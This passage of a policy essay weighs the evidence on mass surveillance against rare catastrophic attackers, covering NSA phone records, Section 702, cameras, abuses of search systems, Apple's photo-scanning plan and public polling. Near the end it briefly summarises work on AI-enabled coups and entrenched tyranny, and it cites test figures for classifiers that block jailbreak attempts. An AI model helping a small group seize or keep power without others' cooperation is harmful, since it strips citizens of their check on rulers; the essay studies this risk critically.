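These figures assume that the tests' errors are unrelated, which is rarely true. A toxicologist reads about poisons and buys laboratory equipment, so software that monitors what people read and software that monitors what they buy may both flag her. Suppose a tenth of the 8 million false alarms concern people like her, who would fail any test of this kind. The second test would then still flag about 807,000 innocent people instead of 8,000. Likewise, a plotter who leaves few traces is likely to escape both tests.

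Using two different AI models does not guarantee independent errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The models were answering exam questions, not assessing police files, but the results suggest that a second test should use a different kind of evidence, such as a call to the toxicologist's employer, and not just a different model.

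### What bulk phone records found

The best-documented trial of bulk surveillance involved phone records. Starting in late 2001, the NSA collected nearly all the call records of certain US phone companies and kept them for five years. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Once an official had reasonable grounds to link a number to terrorism, analysts could trace its contacts up to three calls away. Having the records already let them search faster, and further back in time, than if they had asked each phone company separately.

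After Snowden revealed the programme, the intelligence agencies listed 54 counterterrorism successes for it and for surveillance under Section 702. Twelve involved the phone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent US agency, could examine these cases in classified files. Its chairman, David Medine, told a congressional committee that the board had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation (*Statement of David Medine*, 2014). In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

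The records mostly confirmed what the FBI had already learned by other means. In five cases they showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no telephone link to the United States, which saved investigators time. Two of the board's five members disagreed with parts of the board's analysis, and all five accepted that a tool can be useful without supplying the decisive clue. But the agencies had put forward these 12 cases to show the programme's value, so the lack of a clear success among them is fairly strong evidence against the programme.

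Congress ended the bulk programme in 2015. Phone companies then kept the records and gave the NSA only those within two steps of an approved number. In 2018 the government had 11 targets, but PCLOB notes that the NSA received 434 million records, some of them duplicates, covering more than 19 million phone numbers. Members of the board wrote in its report that the narrower programme led to only 15 intelligence reports and gave the FBI new information only twice. They attributed the poor results partly to changes in technology.

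Both programmes started with a suspicious phone number and traced its contacts. Their results are good evidence that millions of extra call records add little to an investigation already under way. They are weaker evidence about software that reads the messages of people nobody suspects, because neither programme tried that.

### Starting from a known suspect

PCLOB viewed Section 702 much more favourably. Under Section 702, the NSA collects only communications linked to a chosen target's email address or phone number. It had 89,138 targets in 2013. PCLOB reviewed about 20 cases in which the surveillance supported an existing investigation, and about 30 in which it provided the first sign of an unknown plotter or plot. By a rough count, these cases led to well over 100 arrests.

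In September 2009, for example, the NSA was monitoring the email address of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to him, urgently asking for advice about explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver. Agents followed him to New York, where he and several others were planning to bomb the subway within the week. They arrested him soon after he returned to Colorado. The email was specific enough for the FBI to act on at once.

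Base rates explain much of this success. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 people who write to a known terrorist are plotting an attack. The screening test described earlier would flag nearly all 10 plotters and about one innocent person. The test is as accurate as before, but the base rate is now one in 100 instead of one in 8 million.

Section 702 also collects what people say, so its advantage over phone records does not come only from better targeting. Many of the cases came from the agencies' own list, and PCLOB accepted that ordinary court orders might have been enough in some of them. The larger limitation for preventing catastrophe is that the method finds people who contact someone already under suspicion. A plotter who works alone may never do that. (Unlawful searches of the collected messages raise a separate problem, of control and not of detection.)

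### Cameras and ordinary crime

Most research on security cameras is about whether people commit fewer crimes when they know they are on camera, not whether cameras find the few people who matter. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined 40 years of studies and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in areas with cameras compared with areas without them. The reductions were largest and most consistent in car parks, but cameras also reduced crime in residential areas. Schemes had larger effects when staff actively monitored the pictures.

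*CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*, from the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, adds that cameras were more effective when combined with other measures, which makes it harder to tell how much the cameras achieved alone. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, has low confidence in this review. The Victorian Government in Australia notes that it is still unclear how well cameras work on public transport, and that other measures may be cheaper and work better.

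Piza and colleagues found no significant effect on violent crime, which makes sense if cameras work mainly by deterrence. A camera may deter a car thief, but the threat of being caught would not stop Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. To stop those people, somebody has to recognise what they are doing and reach them in time. Station cameras filmed the suicide bombers who killed 52 people in London on 7 July 2005, but the footage helped police identify them only after the attack.

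Identifying an attacker afterwards can still prevent a second attack. Surveillance may also deter people whose help the attacker needs, such as a supplier who fears prison. These benefits are useful against bombers and gunmen, but they come too late if the first attack releases a pandemic virus.

### How lone attackers come to notice

Lone attackers often tell people they know what they intend to do. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Gill, Horgan and Deckert studied 119 terrorists who had acted alone or nearly alone. In 64 per cent of cases, the attacker had told family or friends that he intended some act of terrorism, and in 82 per cent, other people knew about the grievance behind the plot.

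The people who notice such signs do not always tell the police. In a 2018 FBI study of 63 gunmen who attacked people in public places, someone had reported worrying behaviour to the police in about 41 per cent of cases. More often, people spoke to the future gunman himself, and in about half the cases at least one person who had noticed something did nothing. Among the gunmen for whom the researchers could establish the timing, fewer than half had spent a week or more obtaining what they needed for the attack.

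Both studies began with attackers and looked back at their lives, so they show how often attackers give warnings but not how often a warning leads to an attack. To estimate the second, the police would also need to know how many people say similar things and hurt nobody, as with the threshold for reporting ChatGPT users.

The authorities may also already have the right name and not know what to do with it. David Anderson, a British lawyer, reviewed the work of the police and the security service MI5 after four attacks in London and Manchester in 2017. MI5 had at some point investigated three of the six attackers. MI5 then had about 3,000 active suspects and another 20,000 whose cases it had closed. If it takes 20 officers to follow one person around the clock, following all 23,000 would require 460,000 officers.

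Officials can also dismiss a dangerous person because he does not fit their categories. Before Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls in Southport, England, in 2024, people had referred him three times to Prevent, the British programme for those at risk of becoming terrorists. Officials closed his case each time, partly because he had no clear ideology. They already had enough data to find him, but they needed a better judgement of how dangerous he was and someone whose job it was to respond.

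### What AI changes

AI might help with that judgement. A model given the toxicologist's whole file might match her purchases to her published research. AI also makes checking alarms much cheaper. If a preliminary review by software cost a dollar, reviewing all 8 million false alarms from a yearly screen would cost $8 million, less than many police forces spend in a month. However, the software needs more information about the toxicologist to clear her, so reducing false accusations may require searching innocent people's lives more deeply.

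Published error rates are most encouraging for narrow tasks. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its live facial recognition cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025 and raised 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false, or about one for every 300,000 faces scanned. But the cameras were matching faces against a list of particular people, which is much easier than recognising an unknown person's intentions.

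A good average can hide errors that fall mainly on one group. In December 2025 the Home Office published tests of a different system, which British police use to search stored photographs. At one setting, the National Physical Laboratory found false matches for 0.04 per cent of white people, 4 per cent of Asian people and 5.5 per cent of black people. In a system for finding terrorists, a difference that large would repeatedly send investigators to the same communities, whose members might then be less willing to report a real threat.

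AI companies' filters for dangerous requests are closer to what Bostrom has in mind. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that its "constitutional classifiers", which screen for attempts to get help with weapons of mass destruction, cut the success rate of such attempts from 86 to 4.4 per cent in a test with 10,000 artificial prompts. In January 2026 it reported that a newer version refused only 0.05 per cent of requests in ordinary use. At that rate, a system that read a billion messages a day would raise about 500,000 alarms a day. A false alarm is much more serious if it leads the police to open a file than if it makes a chatbot decline to answer.

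None of these evaluations tested whether AI can find an unknown plotter in a real population, and no agency appears to have published such a test. The filters detect dangerous requests, which are usually present in the text, whereas a screening system would have to infer a plan from scattered facts, many of which also fit an innocent explanation.

AI may also leave investigators with less evidence to find. Zazi came to the FBI's attention because he needed advice, and other plotters expose themselves by recruiting helpers. Someone who gets good enough advice from an openly released model may not need to contact anybody, which would reduce the leads that made Section 702 productive. AI therefore seems likely to help investigators most when they already have a short list of suspects, and to help attackers most while they are learning and planning.

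### Which threats can be seen in time

Bostrom writes that whether a state can intercept an attack depends on how long the preparation takes, how observable it is, and whether it looks different from things people should remain free to do. By these tests, threats differ greatly:

| Threat | What others could notice | Likely time to intervene | Most promising way to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb built by a small group | Attempts to get fissile material | Months or years | Controls on materials |
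| Engineered pathogen | Orders for DNA and equipment, and work that resembles ordinary research | Weeks or months | Checks by suppliers and laboratories |
| Bombing by people in touch with known terrorists | Messages and purchases | Days to months | Surveillance of known suspects |
| Lone attack with a gun, knife or vehicle | Often remarks to friends or family | Hours to weeks | Reports from people who know the attacker |
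| Cyberattack by AI agents | The agents' commands | Minutes to days | Monitoring by the AI company |
| Mass-casualty weapon made from household goods | Perhaps nothing until assembly | Perhaps hours | Continuous surveillance of everyone |

Only a weapon that could devastate civilisation and be made from household goods would clearly call for something like the freedom tag, and nobody knows of one. Lone attacks with simple weapons are very hard to intercept, but they cannot kill millions. Engineered pathogens are the most difficult case, because they might kill millions and making them looks much like legitimate biology. Even there, relatively few people ever order DNA, so attackers would make up a far larger share of the people screened if only DNA orders were checked than if the whole population were. The evidence so far therefore favours watching materials and known suspects over watching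 everybody.

A well-designed trial could change that conclusion. An independent body could create realistic records for a few hundred fictional plotters and mix them with the records of several million real people, without telling the system's operators which were which. Experts should write some of the fictional records to be as inconspicuous as possible. If the system found nearly all the plotters and flagged only a few hundred real people, that would be strong evidence for mass screening. A review of classified cases would also provide strong evidence if it found several serious plots that bulk collection had uncovered first and targeted methods would have missed.

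Governments should also track how many investigations begin with a tip or a message to a known suspect. If that number falls because plotters get their advice from AI, targeted surveillance will become less effective than it was when PCLOB reviewed it in 2014.

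## Whether limits on surveillance hold over time

A system that reliably found plotters would still be benign only if its operators kept to its limits for decades, through changes of government, wars and panics. Defenders think good laws and engineering can make this likely. Critics think such systems nearly always end up doing more than people agreed to. Limits can fail in four ways, and each needs a different safeguard:

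| Failure | What happens | Most relevant safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Individual abuse | An official breaks the rules for private reasons | Logs, audits and punishment |
| Function creep | The authorities use the system for purposes beyond those for which people accepted it | Narrow laws, early deletion, and collecting less in the first place |
| Capture | A government turns the system on its critics | Courts and other bodies the government does not control |
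| Permanent entrenchment | Rulers use the system to make their removal practically impossible | Keeping rulers dependent on many people's cooperation |

An audit may catch a jealous police officer, but it does little against a president who appoints the auditors.

### Officials who look up people they know

In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told a US senator that staff had deliberately misused the agency's interception systems in 12 confirmed cases since the start of 2003. Several were examples of the "LoveInt" Garfinkel mentioned. One employee searched six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access. Another found a foreign number in her husband's phone, suspected an affair, and ended up collecting his calls.

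Twelve cases in about ten years is very few for an agency with tens of thousands of staff. But officials said most of the culprits had reported themselves, for example during lie-detector tests to renew their security clearances. If audits missed most of the cases that people confessed to, they probably also missed cases that nobody confessed to.

Roadside cameras that record licence plates give a similar power to thousands of local police officers. In 2023 the police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, used cameras made by Flock, a large US supplier, to track his former girlfriend and her new partner. He searched for their vehicles 228 times in about four months and entered false reasons for the searches. The year before, a lieutenant in another Kansas town used the same company's system to track his estranged wife. The system logged the chief's searches, so investigators could count them, but nobody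 read the log in time to stop him.

### The FBI's searches for Americans

The messages that agencies collect under Section 702 include those of Americans who write to foreign targets, and the FBI can search the collection for an American by name. In May 2023 the court that supervises the programme unsealed an opinion showing that the FBI had used the database improperly 278,000 times, according to McBrien's *Unsealed Surveillance Court Document Reveals 702 Misuse* (2023). Agents had looked up crime victims, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, people arrested at protests after police killed George Floyd, and 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Improperly Searched for U.S. Senator* (2023) describes a later opinion, which found that the FBI had also improperly searched for a US senator and a state judge who had complained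 to the FBI about a police chief.

Few of these searches look like LoveInt. Agents had begun to use a foreign intelligence collection as a general source of information for domestic cases, which is function creep. The searches about the donors and the senator also show how easily a government could use the same habit to watch its opponents, although the published cases do not show that anyone ordered such searches for political advantage.

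The numbers then fell sharply. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a US government fact sheet, gives these totals for the FBI's searches for Americans:

| Year | Searches |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The number of searches in 2025 was about 94 per cent lower than in 2022, despite a rise of about a third in the last year. The government reports that 98.9 per cent of the searches it reviewed followed the rules. If that rate applied to all the searches in 2025, about 80 broke the rules.

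The FBI said the violations in the first opinion came before reforms it began in the summer of 2021, according to AP's *Court says FBI broke rules when scouring foreign intelligence* (2023). In 2024 Congress added its own requirements. Agents generally needed approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching for information about an American, and with few exceptions they could no longer search only for evidence of an ordinary crime. The FBI went further and let only lawyers approve these searches. The Justice Department's inspector general found that compliance improved afterwards, but the office's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* notes that the FBI kept the option of letting other supervisors approve searches again. The review covered only a year, and Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reports that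 the inspectors could not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past".

This is good evidence that outside pressure can restore limits in a surveillance system already running, though it is weakened by an incomplete count of searches. Just Security's *Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* describes an FBI tool that let staff filter the collection for particular Americans without recording this as a search. Justice Department lawyers learned of the tool in August 2024, took several months to decide whether using it counted as searching, and did not get it switched off until early 2025. The published totals for 2024 and 2025 are therefore too low, and outsiders do not know by how much.

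The FBI, CIA and NSA all used such filters, according to Homeland Security News Wire's critical commentary *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* In March 2026 the court objected to the filters but approved another year of surveillance, according to WIRED's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. The government had not released the ruling by September, when its own 180-day period for reviewing it for publication ended. The episode exposes a weakness in relying on audits, because auditors can check only the searches that the software records.

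### What Congress did with Section 702 in 2026

Congress passed Section 702 with an expiry date so that later members would have to decide whether to keep it. In April 2026 the House of Representatives rejected a five-year renewal, then blocked an 18-month one. Kim (2026) reports in *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law* that the House instead agreed to an extension of less than two weeks. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. The bill would have made misuse punishable by up to five years in prison, but it did not require a warrant to search the collected data for an American's communications.

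The bill had little chance in the Senate because House leaders had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports that Congress compromised by extending the law for another 45 days. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House bill, and the law expired a week later.

The surveillance continued because existing court orders remain valid until their own expiry dates, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The court had approved a year of collection in March, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, they would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target was a foreign power or its agent. The surveillance might continue even then, because two senior Republican senators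 have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

Supporters of the programme are trying to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, says they include the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees. One of them, Senator Mark Warner, thinks renewal this year is possible only as part of a larger bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* The annual defence bill is one candidate, but Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that members of Congress fear it may fail.

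More than two dozen groups oppose this plan. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, they argue that members should vote openly on a warrant requirement and that constitutional protections "should not depend on who is president".

The expiry date gave critics bargaining power. It has not yet changed what the agencies collect, and the director of national intelligence testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection. An expiry date is a much stronger limit if collection must stop on that date, but legislators would then face more pressure to renew.

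### When the police want data collected for something else

Singapore launched TraceTogether, a contact-tracing app, in March 2020. Phones recorded which other phones had been nearby, and people who tested positive uploaded the records to the health authorities. Ministers said the data would be used only to trace infections. In January 2021, when nearly 80 per cent of residents had joined, a minister told parliament that the police could demand the data under the Criminal Procedure Code. They had already done so in a murder case. Vivian Balakrishnan, a minister who had given the earlier assurance, said he had not thought of that law when he gave it.

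The assurance was wrong from the start, because an older law already overrode it. The government responded to the criticism, and in February 2021 parliament limited police access to seven categories of serious crime, such as murder and terrorism. This limit was looser than the original promise, but it had legal force, and it held. In 2023 the authorities shut the system down and said they had deleted the data, except for records from the murder case.

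Two contact-tracing apps used in Germany help show how much design matters. Luca recorded who had visited bars and restaurants, and decrypting a guest list required both the venue and the local health office. The law barred the police from using this data. Late in 2021, police in Mainz were investigating a man's death after a fall at a restaurant. According to the app's developers, the health office pretended there had been an infection so that the restaurant would unlock the list, and the police then contacted 21 guests. The government's own app, Corona-Warn-App, kept contact records on users' phones, so there was no central list for the police to request.

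Luca divided the keys to its data between two keyholders, but one cooperated with the police and misled the other. The same could happen with the bank search that Segal and colleagues designed, which requires three agencies to act together. Dividing a key protects people only if the keyholders have reasons to refuse each other and can find out what a request is for.

Police have also used licence-plate cameras for purposes other than those for which many towns bought them. Customers of Flock, a company that sells the cameras, can search one another's, so a camera that a town installed to find stolen cars may help police a thousand miles away. In 2025 the news site 404 Media found that local police had run thousands of searches in connection with immigration enforcement. It also found that a sheriff's office in Texas had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman and recorded the reason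 as her having had an abortion. The sheriff said his officers were worried about her safety, but documents released later showed that they had opened a death investigation. Residents of a town where abortion is legal may have accepted the cameras without expecting such a search.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

The strongest promise of structured transparency is that a system will be unable to do more than people agreed to. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan that came closer to this than most. It wanted to detect known images of child sexual abuse among the photos that people uploaded to iCloud, its storage service, without looking at their other pictures. The system would have worked like this:

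1. Child-protection organisations supply digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple uses only those supplied by at least two organisations in different countries, and puts them on every iPhone in encrypted form.
2. Before uploading a photo, the phone calculates the photo's fingerprint and attaches an encrypted record of the comparison. The phone itself does not learn whether there is a match.
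3. Apple can open the records of matching photos only when an account has about 30 of them.
4. An employee then checks the matches and, if they are real, reports the account to a US child-protection centre.

The third step uses threshold secret sharing. Suppose two matches were enough to recover the secret key, and the key was the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Each match reveals one point on the line. One point doesn't reveal the key, because lines through it cross the axis at every possible height. Only one line fits two points, so a second match reveals the key. For example, points 7 units high at position 1 and 9 units high at position 2 give a key of 5. Apple's version used a curve that required about 30 points.

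Fourteen security researchers, including the cryptography pioneers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, criticised the idea in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021). They argued that the mathematics protects people whose photos are not on the list but does not limit what goes on it. The same software could look for a banned cartoon or a protest leaflet, and users could not tell because the list is encrypted. A software update could also remove the restriction to photos being uploaded to iCloud. They added that scanning software gives hackers something new to attack, and that criminals could alter images to avoid detection. Within two weeks of Apple's announcement, others had produced two different images with the same fingerprint.

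Apple had already promised in August 2021 to refuse any government's request to add other kinds of image. Requiring each entry to come from two organisations in different countries would have made it hard to add one secretly, but would not have helped if a large country had required Apple by law to scan for something else as a condition of doing business there. Apple paused the plan in September 2021, the month before *Bugs in Our Pockets* appeared, and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 it defended this decision by arguing, much as its critics had, that scanning for one type of content could lead to demands to scan for others. The system never ran, so nobody knows whether Apple could have kept its promise.

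The European Commission proposed a much broader law in May 2022. It would have let authorities order messaging services to look for known and new abuse images, and for adults trying to groom children. Services with end-to-end encryption cannot read messages on their servers, so in practice they would have had to scan them on people's phones. In 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version that excluded encrypted messages and limited scanning to cases with a link to suspects. National governments took until November 2025 to agree on their own version, which drops compulsory scanning and allows companies to scan voluntarily. This was only their position for negotiations with the Parliament, and in it they ask the Commission to consider later whether compulsory scanning is necessary.

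Public resistance stopped two scanning plans, one by a company and one by a group of governments, before either system existed. At that point, refusing only meant leaving things as they were. Once scanning software is on every phone, a government can widen the search just by changing the list of what the software looks for.

### Privacy technology as cover

Privacy techniques can also expand surveillance, even when they work as intended. Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024), in *You Still See Me*, argue that this happens because data protection laws mostly regulate the possession and processing of data that can identify someone. If a company encrypts or anonymises data, many of its legal duties shrink or disappear, and it can use the data in ways that were difficult before.

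Their main example is a deal between Google and Mastercard. Google knew which adverts people had seen, and Mastercard knew what they had bought. Secure multiparty computation let the companies link advertising to purchases in shops, which neither could have done alone, without seeing each other's data. Without the technology, privacy law might have discouraged such a deal.

Yew and colleagues describe two further problems. First, some techniques train an AI model on people's own devices, or on data that stays encrypted, which makes it unclear who, if anyone, has collected data. The law may then hold nobody responsible, or may even hold the users responsible. Second, a finished model can be used against people whose data its makers never had. For example, a model trained on anonymous records might show that people who buy a certain combination of products are likely to be in debt, and a lender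 could then use this to assess a new customer.

This is a strong objection to judging a system by how much raw data its operators can see. An agency could comply with every privacy rule while learning more about people each year. The objection does not apply to every use of the same tools. Yew and colleagues praise a study of pay gaps in Boston in which employers contributed encrypted wage data for a calculation announced in advance. That study was acceptable because the question was agreed and the employers contributed voluntarily. A search for plotters could also have an agreed question, but plotters would not volunteer their data.

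### Whether a supplier can hold a state to limits

Governments increasingly depend on privately owned AI models, so a company might be able to impose limits that the law does not. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested this in 2026. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million, under terms that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted its suppliers to allow all lawful uses. It said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, and that a private company should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy.

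Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the law allows more than people might expect. Agencies buy records without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A promise to act lawfully would therefore permit much of what Anthropic wanted to rule out.

Anthropic refused to change its terms. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the defence department. After criticism, OpenAI added a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data.

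Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California suspended Trump's order and Hegseth's declaration, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking out. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a similar declaration under a different law while it considered the case. After these rulings, Anthropic could work with other agencies but was still excluded from defence contracts. In September the company signed the White House accord, which does not address what the government may do with AI models.

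The dispute suggests that a supplier can withhold its own product if it accepts heavy losses, but cannot stop a state from using someone else's. The government had a willing replacement the same day, and it could also run open models that no supplier controls. Anthropic's refusal still made a private contract negotiation public, which probably contributed to OpenAI's new term. Outsiders cannot check how agencies apply that term in classified work.

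The department also had a reasonable point about accountability, since voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. A company can also later permit a use it now forbids. A supplier's veto is easier to defend as a temporary measure while legislators decide than as a permanent substitute for law.

### Could AI make tyranny permanent?

Dictators have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some have refused at decisive moments. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German forces assembled against them did not fire. During the coup attempt of August 1991, elite Soviet troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. Both regimes had enormous surveillance systems, but both collapsed soon afterwards.

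AI could weaken this check. Software can monitor conversations without relying on neighbours as informants, who may become disillusioned. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that if AI systems could replace soldiers and officials, a small group might seize and keep power without many people's cooperation. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that past totalitarian states also changed because leaders died and because people could see that life was better abroad. He thought a totalitarian world government would be especially dangerous because people would have no other countries to compare it with. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's proposal, which calls for strong global governance as well as surveillance.

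What makes entrenchment different from ordinary abuse is the difficulty of recovery. Let f be the chance each year that a free society loses control of its surveillance system, and r the chance each year that a society which has lost control regains it. Over a very long time, the share of years spent under abusive control is

f / (f + r).

If f is 1 per cent and r is 10 per cent, the share is about 9 per cent. If AI reduces r to 0.1 per cent and leaves f unchanged, the share rises to about 91 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone who thinks abuse is rare might still refuse to build such a system.

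The best evidence that AI helps autocrats comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues compared local reports of unrest with police purchases of facial recognition, and found that local authorities bought more of it after unrest. To test whether the technology reduced protest, they used the weather, since people are more likely to protest on fine days. Fine weather increased protests less in places that had bought more facial recognition. The companies that won these contracts later developed more new software, for commercial customers as well as for the government.

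Many people have expected repression to hold back innovation and so weaken autocracies in the long run. Beraja and colleagues instead describe a cycle in which spending on repression funds innovation, which then makes repression more effective. However, their study measures only reported protests, and officials who buy cameras may also take other measures against unrest. It also covers only a few years, too short a period to show much about whether the cycle would last.

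Other evidence suggests that the Chinese state still needs people. The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that Chinese surveillance relies heavily on the Communist Party's organisation and on very large numbers of informers. In November 2022, protests against Covid restrictions spread through many Chinese cities despite the cameras. The police traced some participants, but the government abandoned most restrictions within weeks. Present systems can therefore make protest more dangerous without preventing it. This evidence applies less to a future state whose AI could also replace the police.

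### Where limits have held

Nielsen notes that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seem to have done little harm. He says he would not have been surprised in 2000 to hear that abuses by 2023 would be orders of magnitude worse than they were. Part of the reason may be that other institutions restrained them, since companies have customers to lose and the NSA works under courts, elections and a free press. If so, their record is weak evidence of how their databases would be used in a country where those institutions had failed.

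Some limits have held because the data did not exist, so they did not depend on officials' restraint. In 2016 a US grand jury demanded information from the messaging service Signal about two phone numbers. One had no account, and Signal could supply only the times when the other number's user had joined and last connected.

Governments have also dismantled systems. A new British government abolished its predecessor's identity cards in 2010, and in early 2011 a minister helped to destroy the hard drives that held the register. Only about 15,000 people had cards, so nobody relied on them much. Removing a system that every bank, employer and police force used would have been far harder.

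The US census shows that a limit can hold, fail and be restored. The law kept people's answers confidential until 1942, when wartime legislation lifted the protection. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer found that the Census Bureau then gave the Secret Service the names of Japanese Americans living in Washington. Congress restored confidentiality after the war, and the protection has largely held since. The census had seemed harmless for decades, and its records did the most harm when the people in them were most unpopular.

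### Which cases people hear about

Neither collection of cases is a fair sample. Journalists report misuse but rarely report that officials used a database properly, so news readers will tend to overestimate how often limits fail. On the other hand, people who misuse surveillance try to hide it, and the most successful abuses may never become public. The Stasi's files, for example, were opened only because East Germany had collapsed.

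Careful oversight can also make a surveillance system look worse than systems with less oversight. People know about the FBI's 278,000 improper searches because a court demanded records and later published its findings. When an agency buys location data from a broker, there may be no court and no comparable record, so the agency may appear to have committed no violations. A fall in reported abuse can mean better behaviour, weaker auditing or, as with the FBI's filter tool, searches that nobody counted.

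Researchers could get a better estimate by listing every large surveillance system that a group of countries started in, say, 2000 and following all of them, whether or not they caused a scandal. They would record each change in who could use the data, what they could use it for, and how long the authorities kept it. Such official changes usually leave traces in laws and contracts, so the study would measure function creep fairly well. It would be much worse at measuring secret abuse, and it could reveal almost nothing about permanent entrenchment, because after one case there might never be another.

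## Whether people would accept it

Even if a surveillance system found plotters and kept to its limits, it would be attractive only if people chose it knowing how it worked. A lack of protest does not show that they have chosen it. A woman who walks past a police camera every morning may approve of it, or she may dislike it but think complaining is useless or have no other route to work.

Many people seem resigned to surveillance. *Ctrl-Shift* (2021), a study of attitudes to privacy, cites research suggesting that people tolerate government surveillance because they feel they neither understand nor control it. Pew Research Center has found that most Americans think nobody can get through daily life without companies or the government collecting data about them. Polls are therefore better evidence of consent when they describe the system and its drawbacks, but few do.

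### What people tell pollsters

YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,003 adult US citizens. Twenty per cent said that collecting and analysing Americans' phone and internet data was justified to combat terrorism and crime, while 59 per cent called it an unnecessary intrusion. Asked whether they would sacrifice more privacy "if it resulted in less crime and terrorism", 34 per cent said they would and 38 per cent said they wouldn't. The second set of answers applies only if the surveillance works, and the record of bulk phone collection gives reason to doubt that it does.

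British answers also depend on the question. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* describes a February 2026 poll of 970 adults in England and Wales, in which 64 per cent supported 40 new police vans with live facial recognition to identify wanted criminals and 17 per cent opposed them. Respondents would rather lose some privacy in public than make it harder for the police to catch criminals, by 53 to 24 per cent. Three months later, McDonald's *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* (2026) reported an Opinium poll in which almost 60 per cent saw the technology as a step towards a surveillance state. Someone could reasonably give both answers, but a politician who quotes only one of these polls will mislead people.

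*International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities* (Jungherr, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six police uses of AI were, such as live facial recognition and crime prediction. People who thought AI was good for society were much more likely to approve, and trust in institutions and worries about security also mattered. Jungherr concludes that views of AI policing don't just reflect attitudes to privacy, and that media coverage may overstate public resistance.

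A 2019 survey of four countries had similar results. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, reports that 67 per cent of Chinese respondents accepted facial recognition, compared with 50 per cent of Americans, 48 per cent of Britons and 38 per cent of Germans. Chinese respondents may have hesitated to criticise state surveillance, which would make their figure too high. *Facial Recognition* (2020), the original study, found that people who expected the technology to improve security were more likely to accept it, but people who saw crime as a national concern were not.

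Support therefore seems to depend heavily on whether people believe surveillance works. No respondents in these polls were told how many innocent people a search for rare plotters would flag, or asked about a system like Drexler's, which would report only serious threats. So the polls can't show whether people would accept such a system once they understood it.

### What changes the answer

*What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers*, a 2026 survey of 1,435 American adults by the National Policing Institute, shows how much the purpose matters. While 88.3 per cent accepted police use of the cameras to find missing or abducted children, only 17.7 per cent accepted their use to monitor protests. Overall, 54.4 per cent opposed police use of the cameras in their community, so at least two-fifths of respondents must have opposed the cameras while accepting their use to find children. These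 people may expect that cameras installed for one purpose will be used for others too, as has happened in many American towns.

Acceptance also depends heavily on who is being watched. In the YouGov poll, 75 per cent thought it acceptable for the government to monitor the online activity of suspected terrorists, but only 24 per cent said the same of US citizens. The type of data mattered less, with 42 per cent willing to let the government see a citizen's medical records, at least during a criminal investigation, compared with 70 per cent for public social media posts.

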